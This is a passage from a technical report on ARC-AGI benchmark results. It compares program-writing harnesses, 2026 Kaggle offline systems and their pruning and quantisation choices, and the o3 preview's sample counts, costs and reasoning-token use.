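The correctness score measures how well the program reproduces the demonstrations. To score transfer, a reasoning model looks at the test input without its answer and judges whether the program will work on it. In one task, every demonstration has a red dividing line, but the test inputs have a yellow one and a green one. A program that looks for red fits every demonstration but gets a low transfer score. The simplicity score favors short programs with few fixed numbers and colors.

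The two small terms decide between programs that fit equally well, and they can outweigh a small error. Suppose there are three demonstrations, correctness is averaged over them, and two programs both have full marks for simplicity. A program that fits all three but has a transfer score of zero gets 0.93. One that gets a single cell wrong but transfers perfectly gets about 0.97, because Imbue's formula deducts about a tenth of the marks for a nearly correct grid.

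Imbue ran the same code and prompts with three models on the public set. Kimi K2.5, an open model, went from 12.1% to 34.0% at $2.67 per task. Gemini 3 Flash went from 34.0% to 61.4% at $2.42, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1% at $8.71. There are no verified scores, because ARC Prize had put new community submissions on hold.

Imbue's score of 95.1% would probably be lower on hidden tasks. When Imbue published its results, the top single model on ARC Prize's leaderboard was Gemini 3 Deep Think, with 84.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also on the leaderboard, so it scored at most 84.6% on the semi-private tasks, at least 3.5 points below its score on the public ones.

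### A cheap harness on ARC-AGI-1

Moghe and Chin tested their two program-writing systems, mentioned earlier, on the older ARC-AGI-1 benchmark with a much smaller budget, but they measured the effect of each addition on the same 400 public tasks. They used DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode switched off.

| Version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 15.50% | $0.002 |
| Written reasoning, then the answer | 30.00% | $0.004 |
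| Five agents describe patterns, others write programs | 57.50% | $0.25 |
| The programming agents can request new descriptions | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The first step uses no knowledge of ARC, and reasoning models do it by default. The 52-point total therefore overstates what this harness would add to a current model with thinking switched on. The two harness versions had two attempts per input and the single-call versions had one, but this matters little, since the third version still scored 54.75% with one attempt.

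The third version scored 5.75 points lower without the programming agents' scratchpad, a tool for writing private notes. Removing error feedback lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could be due to chance.

One task shows why new descriptions helped more than corrections. The solver has to draw a border whose thickness depends on the innermost shape. All five programs in the third version used an arithmetic rule about gaps and color numbers. The rule fit all five demonstrations, so there was no error to feed back and correction could not have helped, but it made the test border five cells thick instead of four. In the last version, four of the five programs used the same arithmetic rule, but one agent raised the possibility that the shape mattered, requested new descriptions, and found the right rule.

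The last version solved 45 tasks that the third version failed, and in 31 of them the successful program came from an agent that had requested new descriptions. Moghe and Chin did not run the last version with this option switched off, so it might have solved some of those tasks without new descriptions.

### The gain over the base model

The table compares each system with its base model on the same set of tasks. The last column shows the gain divided by the share of tasks the base model failed.

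| System | Base model | Test set | Alone | With system | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 31% | 54% | 33% |
| Land | GPT-5.2 X-High and two others | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 52.9% | 72.9% | 42% |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | ARC-AGI-2 public | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 public | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 public | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% |
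| Moghe and Chin | DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | ARC-AGI-1 public | 15.5% | 67.25% | 61% |

Imbue advertises a 2.8-fold improvement for Kimi. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved by that measure because it started at 88.1%, and even a perfect score would have been less than a 1.2-fold improvement. Imbue's system removed a larger share of failures for stronger models, but the last step in that trend rests on only about eight tasks, so the trend is suggestive at best.

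Land reports that his system gains 18.7 points over GPT-5.2 Pro, which the system doesn't use. GPT-5.2 X-High is a better baseline because it supplied 21 of the 29 candidates, and the gain over it is 20 points. His abstract also lists Gemini 3 Pro as a "standalone" model with 54.0%, but that is the score of Poetiq's system. The model alone scored 31%. The mistake is easy to make because the leaderboard names Poetiq's entry after the model.

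All of these systems cost far more to run than a single call to the base model, so their gains include any improvement that the extra spending would have produced without a harness.

### How soon single models caught up

The verified systems held their lead for only a few weeks. These are semi-private ARC-AGI-2 scores:

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
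| By January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 3, 2026 | Land | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| By February 27, 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, new version | 84.6% | $13.62 |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads Poetiq by less than one task, so the two are effectively tied, but GPT-5.2 Pro costs half as much. Land submitted his system in mid-December and waited seven weeks for the result. By February 10, a week after ARC Prize announced that result, Claude Opus 4.6 was available, and IntuitionLabs puts its score at 69–75%. Deep Think then beat Land's system by nearly 12 points at about a third of the cost.

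Imbue's best score stood longer, though it was on public tasks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 61.3%, more than Poetiq's system had scored ten months earlier.

A harness that has been overtaken can still be useful, because it can be moved to a newer model. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports 85.28% on the public set with Opus 4.6, using an agent that writes and runs code in an interactive session. But each new model leaves less for a harness to improve. With a model that scores 95.8%, even a perfect harness could solve only about five more tasks.

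In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general refinement techniques would eventually move "behind the API" of commercial systems, meaning that the provider would run them and customers would just see a better model. It also expected the best scores on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and checking that outside developers add.

The scores fit the first prediction. Deep Think is Google's own way of using more computation with Gemini 3. In December it scored 45.1% at $77.16, worse than Poetiq's system with the same model family. Two months later, the new version nearly doubled that score at less than a fifth of the cost. Chollet and colleagues also found that commercial reasoning models check and correct themselves in their traces, which is a form of refinement. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000.

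The rise in scores could come from the providers adopting the outside developers' methods, from better training, or from more ARC-like puzzles in the training data. The providers don't publish enough about their systems for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

The second prediction held for a while. In February 2026, the highest public scores came from harnesses, with Imbue at 95.1% and Confluence Lab reporting 97.9%. By November, single models had reached about the same level on hidden tasks. ARC-AGI-2 no longer has enough unsolved tasks to show whether outside harnesses still have an advantage.

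### Hidden ability or added knowledge?

These gains may come from the harness drawing out an ability that the model already has but uses unreliably, in which case the higher score is evidence of the model's ability. The harness may instead add its designers' knowledge of ARC, and they would then deserve part of the credit for the score, as with a hand-written DSL.

The same harness often works with several models. Imbue didn't change its prompts between Kimi and the two Gemini models, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq applied its technique to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This alone doesn't show that the harnesses would work on tasks other than ARC, because useful advice about ARC could help any model.

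Moghe and Chin provide better evidence by repeating their experiment with another open model, Qwen3-235B, on 99 of the tasks. With a single call and no written reasoning, Qwen3 scored 17% and DeepSeek 15%. With the full harness, Qwen3 reached 55% and DeepSeek 70%. Much of the result must therefore depend on abilities that the single-call score didn't measure, because two models that started nearly level should have gained about the same amount if the harness mainly supplied knowledge.

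Land's failed experiments support the same conclusion. He tried telling the models to look for common ARC patterns such as symmetry, rotation and color mapping, and to identify objects before describing the transformation. The more detailed these instructions were, the worse the system did on the hardest tasks. The final prompt contains little more than the task and a request to explain the answer.

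The designers built knowledge of how the test works into their systems. Imbue penalizes fixed colors because ARC test inputs often change a detail that stays the same in the demonstrations. Land compared nine ways of writing down a grid and found that a poor choice could lower performance by around 10%. Moghe and Chin told their pattern-describing agents to examine symmetries, objects and counts, the kind of advice that hurt Land's system. Chollet and colleagues call the current harnesses domain-specific. Poetiq accepts this description of its ARC solver but says the larger system behind it is meant for general use.

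Part of the gain comes from access to a Python interpreter, which is neither a hidden ability of the model nor knowledge of ARC. ARC Prize tests base models without any means of running code, while Poetiq's and Imbue's systems run every program on the demonstrations.

On balance, the first reading explains more of the gain. The designers supplied a procedure suited to ARC, but the models still had to find the rules, and no hint in these harnesses gives nearly as much help as Wind's 142 grid operations. The procedure needs demonstrations with known answers, so a similar gain is unlikely on problems where attempts can't be checked.

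The base models had also been exposed to ARC before. In ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the correct ARC colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

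## The offline systems of the 2026 Kaggle competition

The ARC Prize Foundation released the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. According to Faisal, four teams passed the target of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, or 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, and Tufa Labs came second. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%, or about 29 tasks.

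EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this was the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize had said the prize would go to the top score because 2026 was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. The four teams above 85% also shared a $150,000 bonus.

Faisal says that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, but neither he nor EconoTimes describes Chen's method or the one Tufa Labs used for ARC-AGI-2. In the summer, Tufa Labs had won a mid-contest prize on ARC-AGI-3 with a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that writes and runs Python. ARC Prize reports that hand-made tools made that model perform worse and that the team credited its gains to better base models and image input. The team may have taken a similar approach to ARC-AGI-2, but this is a guess.

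Two other entrants explain their systems, both of which used open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 series. Frieder reached 87.22% on the semi-private set, and Nguyen and Trinh reached 56.67%. Nguyen and Trinh's paper is useful here because they made 189 runs on the hidden tasks and recorded what they changed between runs.

### A reasoning model with a deadline

Nguyen and Trinh's main experiments used Qwen3.8-27B, a model that writes tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. They first gave it two attempts per test input, with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and it scored 26.81%.

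The plan was too slow for the contest. Each attempt used about 54,000 tokens on average, so two attempts at each of roughly 340 test inputs would need 37 million tokens, and only 21 million were available.

Shorter attempts also have a drawback, because the software ends the model's reasoning when it reaches its limit and makes it answer immediately. In a test on public tasks, 14 of 168 such answers (8%) were right, while attempts that ended by themselves were right 42% to 86% of the time, depending on their length. Part of this difference arises because the model thinks longer about harder tasks, but most attempts that are cut off are still wasted. The team therefore had to finish more attempts within the same twelve hours.

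Nguyen and Trinh got from 26.81% to 44.03% in these steps:

| Change | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81% |
| Model trained on its own correct solutions, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 28.19% |
| Reasoning and answer in one request, faster token generation | 33.61% |
| A Python program after each answer | 37.22% |
| More compressed weights, extra repair attempts | 36.25% |
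| First attempt of up to 48,000 tokens | 37.08% |
| First attempt of up to 56,000 tokens, all first attempts started before any second one | 44.03% |

The jump to 33.61% came from removing repeated work. Previously, when an attempt reached its limit, the solver sent all the reasoning back to the model in a new request for the answer, so the model had to process it all again. Nguyen and Trinh changed the serving software, which runs the model, to end the reasoning and continue straight to the answer. In a separate test, the solver completed 38% more attempts per hour with this change.

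The Python programs improved accuracy while using only 4.5% of the generated tokens. In a test on 172 public inputs, 37 programs reproduced every demonstration, and 27 of those also gave the right test output. Preferring the outputs of these 37 programs to the model's direct answers solved nine more inputs and lost none.

An earlier version of the same idea lowered the score from 26.81% to 21.39%. It asked for the program in a separate request, and rereading the reasoning took about 1.8 of the twelve hours. The run also differed in a few smaller ways, but it shows that a sensible addition to a harness can lower the score if it is slow.

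Under the final schedule, the first attempts would use about 19 million of the 21 million available tokens even if each one reached its 56,000-token limit. That would leave about 2 million for second attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

### How much came from training

Changes to the procedure added almost 16 points while the retrained model stayed the same. Gains of about a point from individual changes could be due to chance, since scores vary between runs of the same system, but the total gain is much too large to be explained that way.

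The training itself seems to have made little difference. Without the contest's time limit, and with one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 63 of the 172 public inputs and the original solved 57. Only the retrained model solved 29 of the inputs, and only the original solved another 23, a difference well within what chance would produce. But Nguyen and Trinh never ran the original model with the final procedure, so we don't know exactly what it would have scored with it.

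Training could also lower the score considerably. They trained another version on a larger set of solutions, about a quarter of them written by other models. With the same code as the 44.03% run, it scored 29.03%. They did not find out why, but the new version may have taken longer to finish its reasoning, causing the limit to cut off more attempts.

Another version was trained on explanations written by someone who already knew the answer. It apparently learned to state a rule without first looking for one, since 149 of its 172 attempts began with the words "Solution summary" and none of those 149 was correct.

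### The 42.36% comparison

The original model scored 42.36% in ARC Prize's test, without the time limit and at a cost of $0.45 per task. This is only two tasks below Nguyen and Trinh's best run. Their harness may do nothing except make up for the time limit, but that would be true only if 42.36% were the best the model could do with unlimited time.

In ARC Prize's test, which had no time limit, the original model solved 40 of the 120 public tasks. Nguyen and Trinh, also without a time limit, got complete answers to 52 tasks from the same model. They had fixed a fault in which the model produced its end-of-turn marker in the middle of its reasoning, which caused the software to return an empty answer. At the model's low reasoning setting, this had happened in 11 of 26 requests on a set of easy tasks. They did not repeat ARC Prize's test, so it is unclear whether the fault explains any of the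 12-task difference.

Their other runs show how much the deadline changes which procedure is best:

| Procedure | No time limit, public tasks | Twelve hours, semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 49.86% | 26.81% |
| Original model, longer attempts | 53.33% | 18.89% |
| Original model, program after each answer | 54.03% | 21.39% |
| Retrained model, one long and one shorter attempt | 44.5% | 44.03% |

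Longer attempts and programs both helped the original model when time was unlimited, but both hurt it in the contest because many inputs got no answer. The final schedule loses almost nothing to the deadline, but gives up about ten points that the model could reach with longer attempts. The ten points are only a rough estimate because the columns use different tasks and, to a lesser extent, different settings.

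A system's score can't be divided into fixed numbers of points for the model, the harness and the time limit. How much a harness adds depends on how much computation is available, and here much of its function was to allocate that computation.

### Fitting a larger model into the same processors

Nguyen and Trinh gained another 12.64 points by switching to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Frieder also used. The model is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to ten of them. It has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for any one token, so it can be fast for its size. It also has a lookup table of 51 billion parameters, which can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. Frieder's figure of 176 billion parameters matches the sum of the two.

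All the experts must be in the graphics processors' memory, even though each token uses only a few. They account for 120.8 billion parameters, and the four processors have 96 gigabytes between them. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning reduces it by deleting whole experts. The following table gives the approximate size of the experts alone.

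| Experts kept per layer | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 242 GB | 60 GB | 45 GB |
| 384 | 181 GB | 45 GB | 34 GB |
| 296 | 140 GB | 35 GB | 26 GB |

Nguyen and Trinh stored the experts at 4 bits per weight, and Frieder at 3. At 4 bits, all 512 experts fit in memory but leave too little space for the key-value cache. This cache holds intermediate results for every token the model has read or written in an unfinished attempt, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. It had room for about 548,000 tokens, enough for roughly 19 attempts at once. A simulation of the contest run left 160 of about 343 inputs unanswered. The actual score was 25.00%, although a software fault that restarted any attempt lasting over two hours also lowered the score.

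To decide which experts to delete, the team started from published lists that rank each expert *j* by

*S<sub>j</sub>* = average of *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) × ‖*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)‖

over all the tokens *x* that the router sends to it. Here *g<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the weight the router gives the expert, and ‖*f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*)‖ is the size of the expert's output. An expert with a low score changes the result very little. The lists came from someone else's measurements on coding work, so the team also recorded which experts the model used on ARC training tasks. They then compared several selections on 82 public test inputs, with three attempts at each:

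| Experts kept per layer | How the team chose them | Correct attempts out of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | All experts | 78 |
| 384 | Highest *S<sub>j</sub>* | 87 |
| 288 | Highest *S<sub>j</sub>* | 66 |
| 288 | Used most often on ARC | 58 |
| 288 | Highest *S<sub>j</sub>*, with those ARC hardly uses swapped out | 80 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm, but deleting nearly half did, unless the team combined the two criteria. Choosing experts purely by how often they were used on ARC worked worst, perhaps because a rarely used expert can still be important when it is used.

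The best 288-expert version still found correct grids, but more than a third of its Python programs would not run, mostly because of indentation errors. The pruning had removed experts that matter for writing code. When the team restored eight experts per layer, chosen mainly for their use in programs, the share of broken programs fell from 37.6% to 5.5% in a matched test.

The pruned model had 296 experts per layer. Together with a more compact cache format, this left room for almost two million tokens and 56 requests at once. Pruning raised total output because more attempts could run at the same time, but it hardly changed the time per generation step at a given number of requests.

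The score rose to 32.64% with 384 experts, then to 44.17% with 288 experts and the restarting fault fixed. It reached 53.33% after the team restored the coding experts and made several other changes at once. One simple change was to state the size of each grid in the prompt and put every row on its own line, which added about five points in a separate test. The solver also began to reuse any program that was written for one test input and fitted all the demonstrations, so that it could supply answers for the task's other inputs.

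For the last runs, the team let the model test a program on the demonstrations up to twice before answering. These runs scored between 54.44% and 56.67%, but the testing tool probably contributed little. In a full-length trial on public tasks, the system solved 104 of 172 inputs with the tool and 103 without it.

### Frieder's agents

Frieder scored 30.55 points more than Nguyen and Trinh with the same base model, processors and time limit. His system gives the model far more freedom. It runs on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and works on each task in two stages:

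1. Several independent agents each get a separate workspace, where they write transformation programs and test them.
2. A refiner inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.

Separate workspaces prevent one agent's mistaken idea from influencing the others, much as Land kept his attempts independent. The refiner has a similar role to Land's judges, but Frieder's system has to run the agents and the refiner on one compressed model.

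Agents put a particular strain on the hardware because they repeatedly pause to run code. If the server discards an agent's state during each pause, the model has to reprocess the whole session afterwards. Nguyen and Trinh's separate program request wasted a lot of computation in the same way. Frieder changed the serving software to preserve this state and moved part of the stored history from the graphics processors to ordinary memory.

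He also trained a small "drafter" on records of the agents' work. The drafter predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time. This works best when the text is predictable to the drafter, so training it on many agent sessions helps.

Storing the experts with 3 bits means rounding every parameter to one of eight levels within its group. To limit the loss of accuracy, Frieder used quantisation-aware distillation, in which the compressed model learns to imitate a more accurate one while the rounding is in place, so it can adjust to the rounding errors.

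The server recorded each agent's exact tokens and the probability the model gave each one. Frieder used these records for more distillation and for offline reinforcement learning, which trains the model on past sessions to make successful behaviour more likely. One of his selected submissions used weights from this training. Unlike NVARC's weights, these do not change on the hidden tasks.

Frieder concludes that no single technique explains the score, which comes from many design, inference and training choices. Nguyen and Trinh's results support this, since most of their individual changes added only a few points. Their testing tool, which let the model run its programs, made almost no difference, which suggests that running programs isn't enough to explain the 30-point gap. But the tool allowed only two checks within a fixed token budget, while Frieder's agents work in complete coding environments.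 Nguyen and Trinh also didn't train Flash-Next further, so the gap could come from the agents, the training or both.

The result does show that a harness can do more than recover the performance lost to the time limit. With no time limit and two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens, Nguyen and Trinh's unpruned Flash-Next scored 49.31% on the public tasks. Frieder's pruned and heavily rounded version scored 87.22% on hidden tasks within twelve hours. The two task sets differ, but not by enough to explain the 38-point gap.

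### Systems without a large language model

The specialised small models also improved in 2026, but far less. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the Kaggle public leaderboard. It is about one-fiftieth the size of NVARC's model, and its score would have beaten every entry in the 2025 contest.

The 35.69% is also a big improvement on earlier small networks. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that Vakde's low-cost network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. But developers may still make many practice puzzles for a model trained "from scratch", so the 35.69% could depend on a great deal of preparation.

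Nguyen and Trinh improved NVARC's released model as well. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised its average from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better scheduling brought it to 33.06%. These are the main 2026 results on the semi-private set, together with the pairing of AlexNot and NVARC described earlier:

| System | Main component | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frieder | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as coding agents | 87.22% |
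| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03% |
| Small model reported by Faisal | 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Nguyen and Trinh | NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model | 33.06% (average) |
| Case and Danger | AlexNot with NVARC's system | 31.53% |

The three systems without a large reasoning model use quite different methods, but their scores are within about four points of each other. All three score well below the systems that have one.

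Combining the two kinds did not help either. Nguyen and Trinh ran NVARC's model for 4.5 of the 12 hours and Qwen3.8-27B for the rest, then merged the answers. This scored 40.28%, compared with 44.03% for Qwen alone, so NVARC's answers did not make up for the time taken from Qwen. The loss could be chance, but there was no sign of the large gains that pooling different solvers had brought in 2024.

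### What remains of the contrast

In 2025 it made sense to contrast Kaggle systems with reasoning language models, because NVARC's winning model wrote only grids. Frieder's system, however, is a general reasoning model that writes code, like the commercial models that outside developers put into their harnesses. If Chen's system is similar, the contrast no longer applies at the top of the contest, though it still applies to the lower-ranked 76-million-parameter model.

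The scores have also moved closer. ARC Prize measured Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9% on the semi-private set, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.2% and GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Frieder's 87.22% lies between the first two. A year earlier, NVARC's 27.64% was about 27 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, while Frieder's system is now less than nine points behind GPT-6.2. But the gap in points is smaller partly because there is little room left above 90%. GPT-6.2 fails 4.2% of the tasks and Frieder's system fails 12.8%, three times as many, whereas in late 2025 the ratio was about 1.6.

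Chen's 91.25% is closer still, but it comes from the private set, so we can't subtract it from GPT-6.2's score with much confidence.

The two groups' scores still come from different testing procedures. Frieder's score measures his whole system, whereas ARC Prize's scores measure models with no added harness. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 25.00% on the same hidden tasks, with the same processors and twelve-hour limit, before Nguyen and Trinh removed any of its experts.

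## What a single model's score already contains

ARC Prize adds no harness when it tests a commercial model on the two grid benchmarks, but the provider can run many attempts behind its API, have the model write a book's worth of reasoning before it answers, or train it on ARC tasks beforehand. Kaggle teams and harness developers use much the same methods openly. A score such as GPT-6.2's 95.8% may therefore reflect more than one model answering once.

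ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* splits commercial models into base language models, which answer in a single pass without extended reasoning, and reasoning systems. It plots each reasoning system as connected points, one for each level of reasoning, and the line typically flattens as thinking time increases.

### The o3 preview of December 2024

OpenAI's o3 is an unusually well-documented case because the number of samples behind each answer is public. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version on ARC-AGI-1 at two settings that OpenAI specified. One used 6 samples per task and the other 1,024. These are the results, with the costs that ARC Prize now lists:

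| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private set, o3's output works out to about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings. The higher setting used more tokens because it generated 171 times as many samples. Each sample was about as long as one of Qwen3.8-27B's in Nguyen and Trinh's first contest runs. At the higher setting, o3 generated 57 million tokens per task in an average of 13.8 minutes, which is possible only if many samples were generated at the same time.

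The 87.5% is therefore the score of an ensemble. ARC Prize didn't report how the 1,024 samples were reduced to the two answers that ARC-AGI-1 allows. It may have been by a vote, or a second model may have rated the answers. The 75.7% also comes from pooling attempts, but only six.

The public-set figures are harder to interpret. They work out to about 46,000 tokens per sample at the lower setting and 23,000 at the higher one. ARC Prize describes the higher setting as using 172 times the computation, but on the public set it used only 86 times as many tokens.

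On the semi-private set, the extra samples raised the score by 11.8 points, or around 1.6 points per doubling in samples, and removed about half of the remaining failures. With only six samples, o3 already had most of its advantage over earlier models.

ARC Prize argued that nobody could have reached o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Greenblatt's experiment mostly supports this, since GPT-4o scored 43% with 2,048 programs per task, far below o3's score with six samples. But one o3 sample contains much more text than a short Python program, so comparing the number of samples understates o3's search.

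### One run, three prices

The reported cost of the o3 preview has changed twice, although the number of tokens has not. OpenAI hadn't set a price for the model, so ARC Prize had to estimate one. It first gave a cost of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public set, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an older and very expensive OpenAI model, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives these costs per task:

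| Price used from | Per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

This explains the figures in the press. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* that the estimate for the larger setting had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. The later cut to $4,560 made that headline outdated.

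The $167 per task for the six-sample public run seems to be left over from before the last revision. It still matches the o1-pro price, but at $80 per million tokens it would be about $22.

The six-sample run took first place on the public leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000. At the o1-pro price, the semi-private part alone would have cost about $20,000.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

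The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview, which had scored 75.7% with six samples. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview, and said that the released model has less computation available per answer. The released model accepts images, and OpenAI tuned it for chat and other products.

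Training on ARC may explain part of the gap. In December, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 tasks), but gave no further details. ARC Prize's April post refers to 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include evaluation tasks. The December wording is more specific and probably correct. OpenAI did not train the released model directly on ARC, though ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely because the tasks are public.

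The public training tasks are meant for developers to train on, and the Kaggle teams use them too. But when ARC Prize published the preview's scores, it had not tested a version without this training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped. Comparing the preview with the April release doesn't show this either, because the model, the computation and the training all changed.

The high setting of the released o3 has no official score. It returned answers for only 37 of the 100 semi-private tasks, too few for ARC Prize to include the run on its leaderboard. Of those answers, 82% were right, but that figure greatly overstates the model's accuracy on the full set because the easier tasks tended to come back first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. The medium setting returned 93 answers, and its 53% score counts the seven missing ones as failures.

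Anyone who sets a Kaggle entry beside "o3" therefore has to say which o3. The name covers ARC-AGI-1 scores from 41% to 87.5%.

### Chains of thought as program search

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Chollet argued in ARC Prize's post on the preview that o3 solved ARC tasks by searching through possible chains, and that this was a form of program search.

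In Chollet's account, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. This works well on familiar problems, but an ARC task needs a new combination of known steps. Chollet thought that o3 could write such a combination in words and then follow it. He supposed that it generated many chains of thought and used another model to judge which were promising, somewhat as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through moves in a board game.

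A reasoning model can also search by proposing a rule in words, testing it on the demonstrations and revising it, much as Poetiq's loop does with Python programs. In one trace that Chollet and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks a requirement and writes, "I need to re-examine the box configuration".

Chollet also said that the analogy fails in two ways. First, a Python program can be run on the demonstrations to check whether it fits them, but a model has to evaluate instructions in English, and it may make mistakes when the problem is unfamiliar. Second, AlphaZero learned on its own by playing, whereas Chollet believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that people had written and experts had labelled.

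He acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked, and the token counts support his account less than he suggested. He attributed the tens of millions of tokens per task to exploring an enormous number of paths, including backtracking. But 57 million tokens is 1,024 samples of 56,000 each, and independent attempts followed by a vote would use just as many. Each attempt may well involve a search, but the total is so large because the attempts are repeated.

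Chollet and colleagues later wrote that a chain of thought is itself a program, and that more reasoning tokens make it a longer one. This seems less convincing, because under the minimum description length principle a longer program for the same task is a worse one, and a puzzle's rule doesn't get longer when a model spends more time on it. A long chain makes more sense as the record of a search that includes the rule somewhere.

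### 96 tokens or 138,000

The clearest example is the ARC-AGI-1 task mentioned earlier, on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, or a few sentences, and Deep Think used 138,000, enough to fill a novel. Finding the rule can't have required that much text, since Gemini 3 Pro found it with so little. Chollet and colleagues observed that higher reasoning modes tend to produce more text even when a task doesn't require it.

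OpenAI's models did this as well. On tasks that the released o3 solved at both its medium and high settings, it consistently used more tokens at the high setting to reach the same answer. Wrong answers also tended to be longer than right ones, because the model keeps generating tokens when it hasn't found a solution.

The ratio of 1,400 to 1 is probably far from typical. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think cost about 95 times as much per task as Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. ARC Prize mentions provisional costs based on Gemini 3 Pro's prices in its leaderboard notes, probably referring to Deep Think. If so, Deep Think used about 95 times as many tokens on average. It scored 45.1%, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its failure rate was about a fifth lower.

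It isn't clear how much of this is one long chain of thought and how much is several shorter ones. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several ideas in parallel, but the figure of 138,000 tokens doesn't show how many chains it ran or how it chose between them. For the o3 preview, the number of samples is public but the selection method isn't, and for the released o3 neither is known. ARC Prize noted that models with a single chain of thought tended to level off at around 30% on ARC-AGI-1. It wondered whether o3's 53% came from better sampling inside the model, but called this speculative too.

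This makes the leaderboard categories a little arbitrary. If an outside developer ran Gemini 3 Pro several times in parallel and chose among the answers, ARC Prize would list the result as a refinement system, but it counts the result as a model if Google does the same thing inside Deep Think.

### Verified scores by reasoning setting

The highest verified single-model scores on ARC-AGI-2 are those from November 2026 given earlier, led by GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Each was measured at one level of reasoning, and the same model can score differently with more or less.

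ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives three points for one model, a cheap one that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026. Here they are with some older semi-private scores, including those of o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released together with o3:

| Model and setting | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | April 2025 | 1.6% | $0.05 |
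| o4-mini, medium | April 2025 | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| o3, low | April 2025 | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| o3, medium | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 64,000-token thinking setting | December 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, low | July 2026 | 46.0% | no figure |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, high | July 2026 | 56.0% | no figure |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

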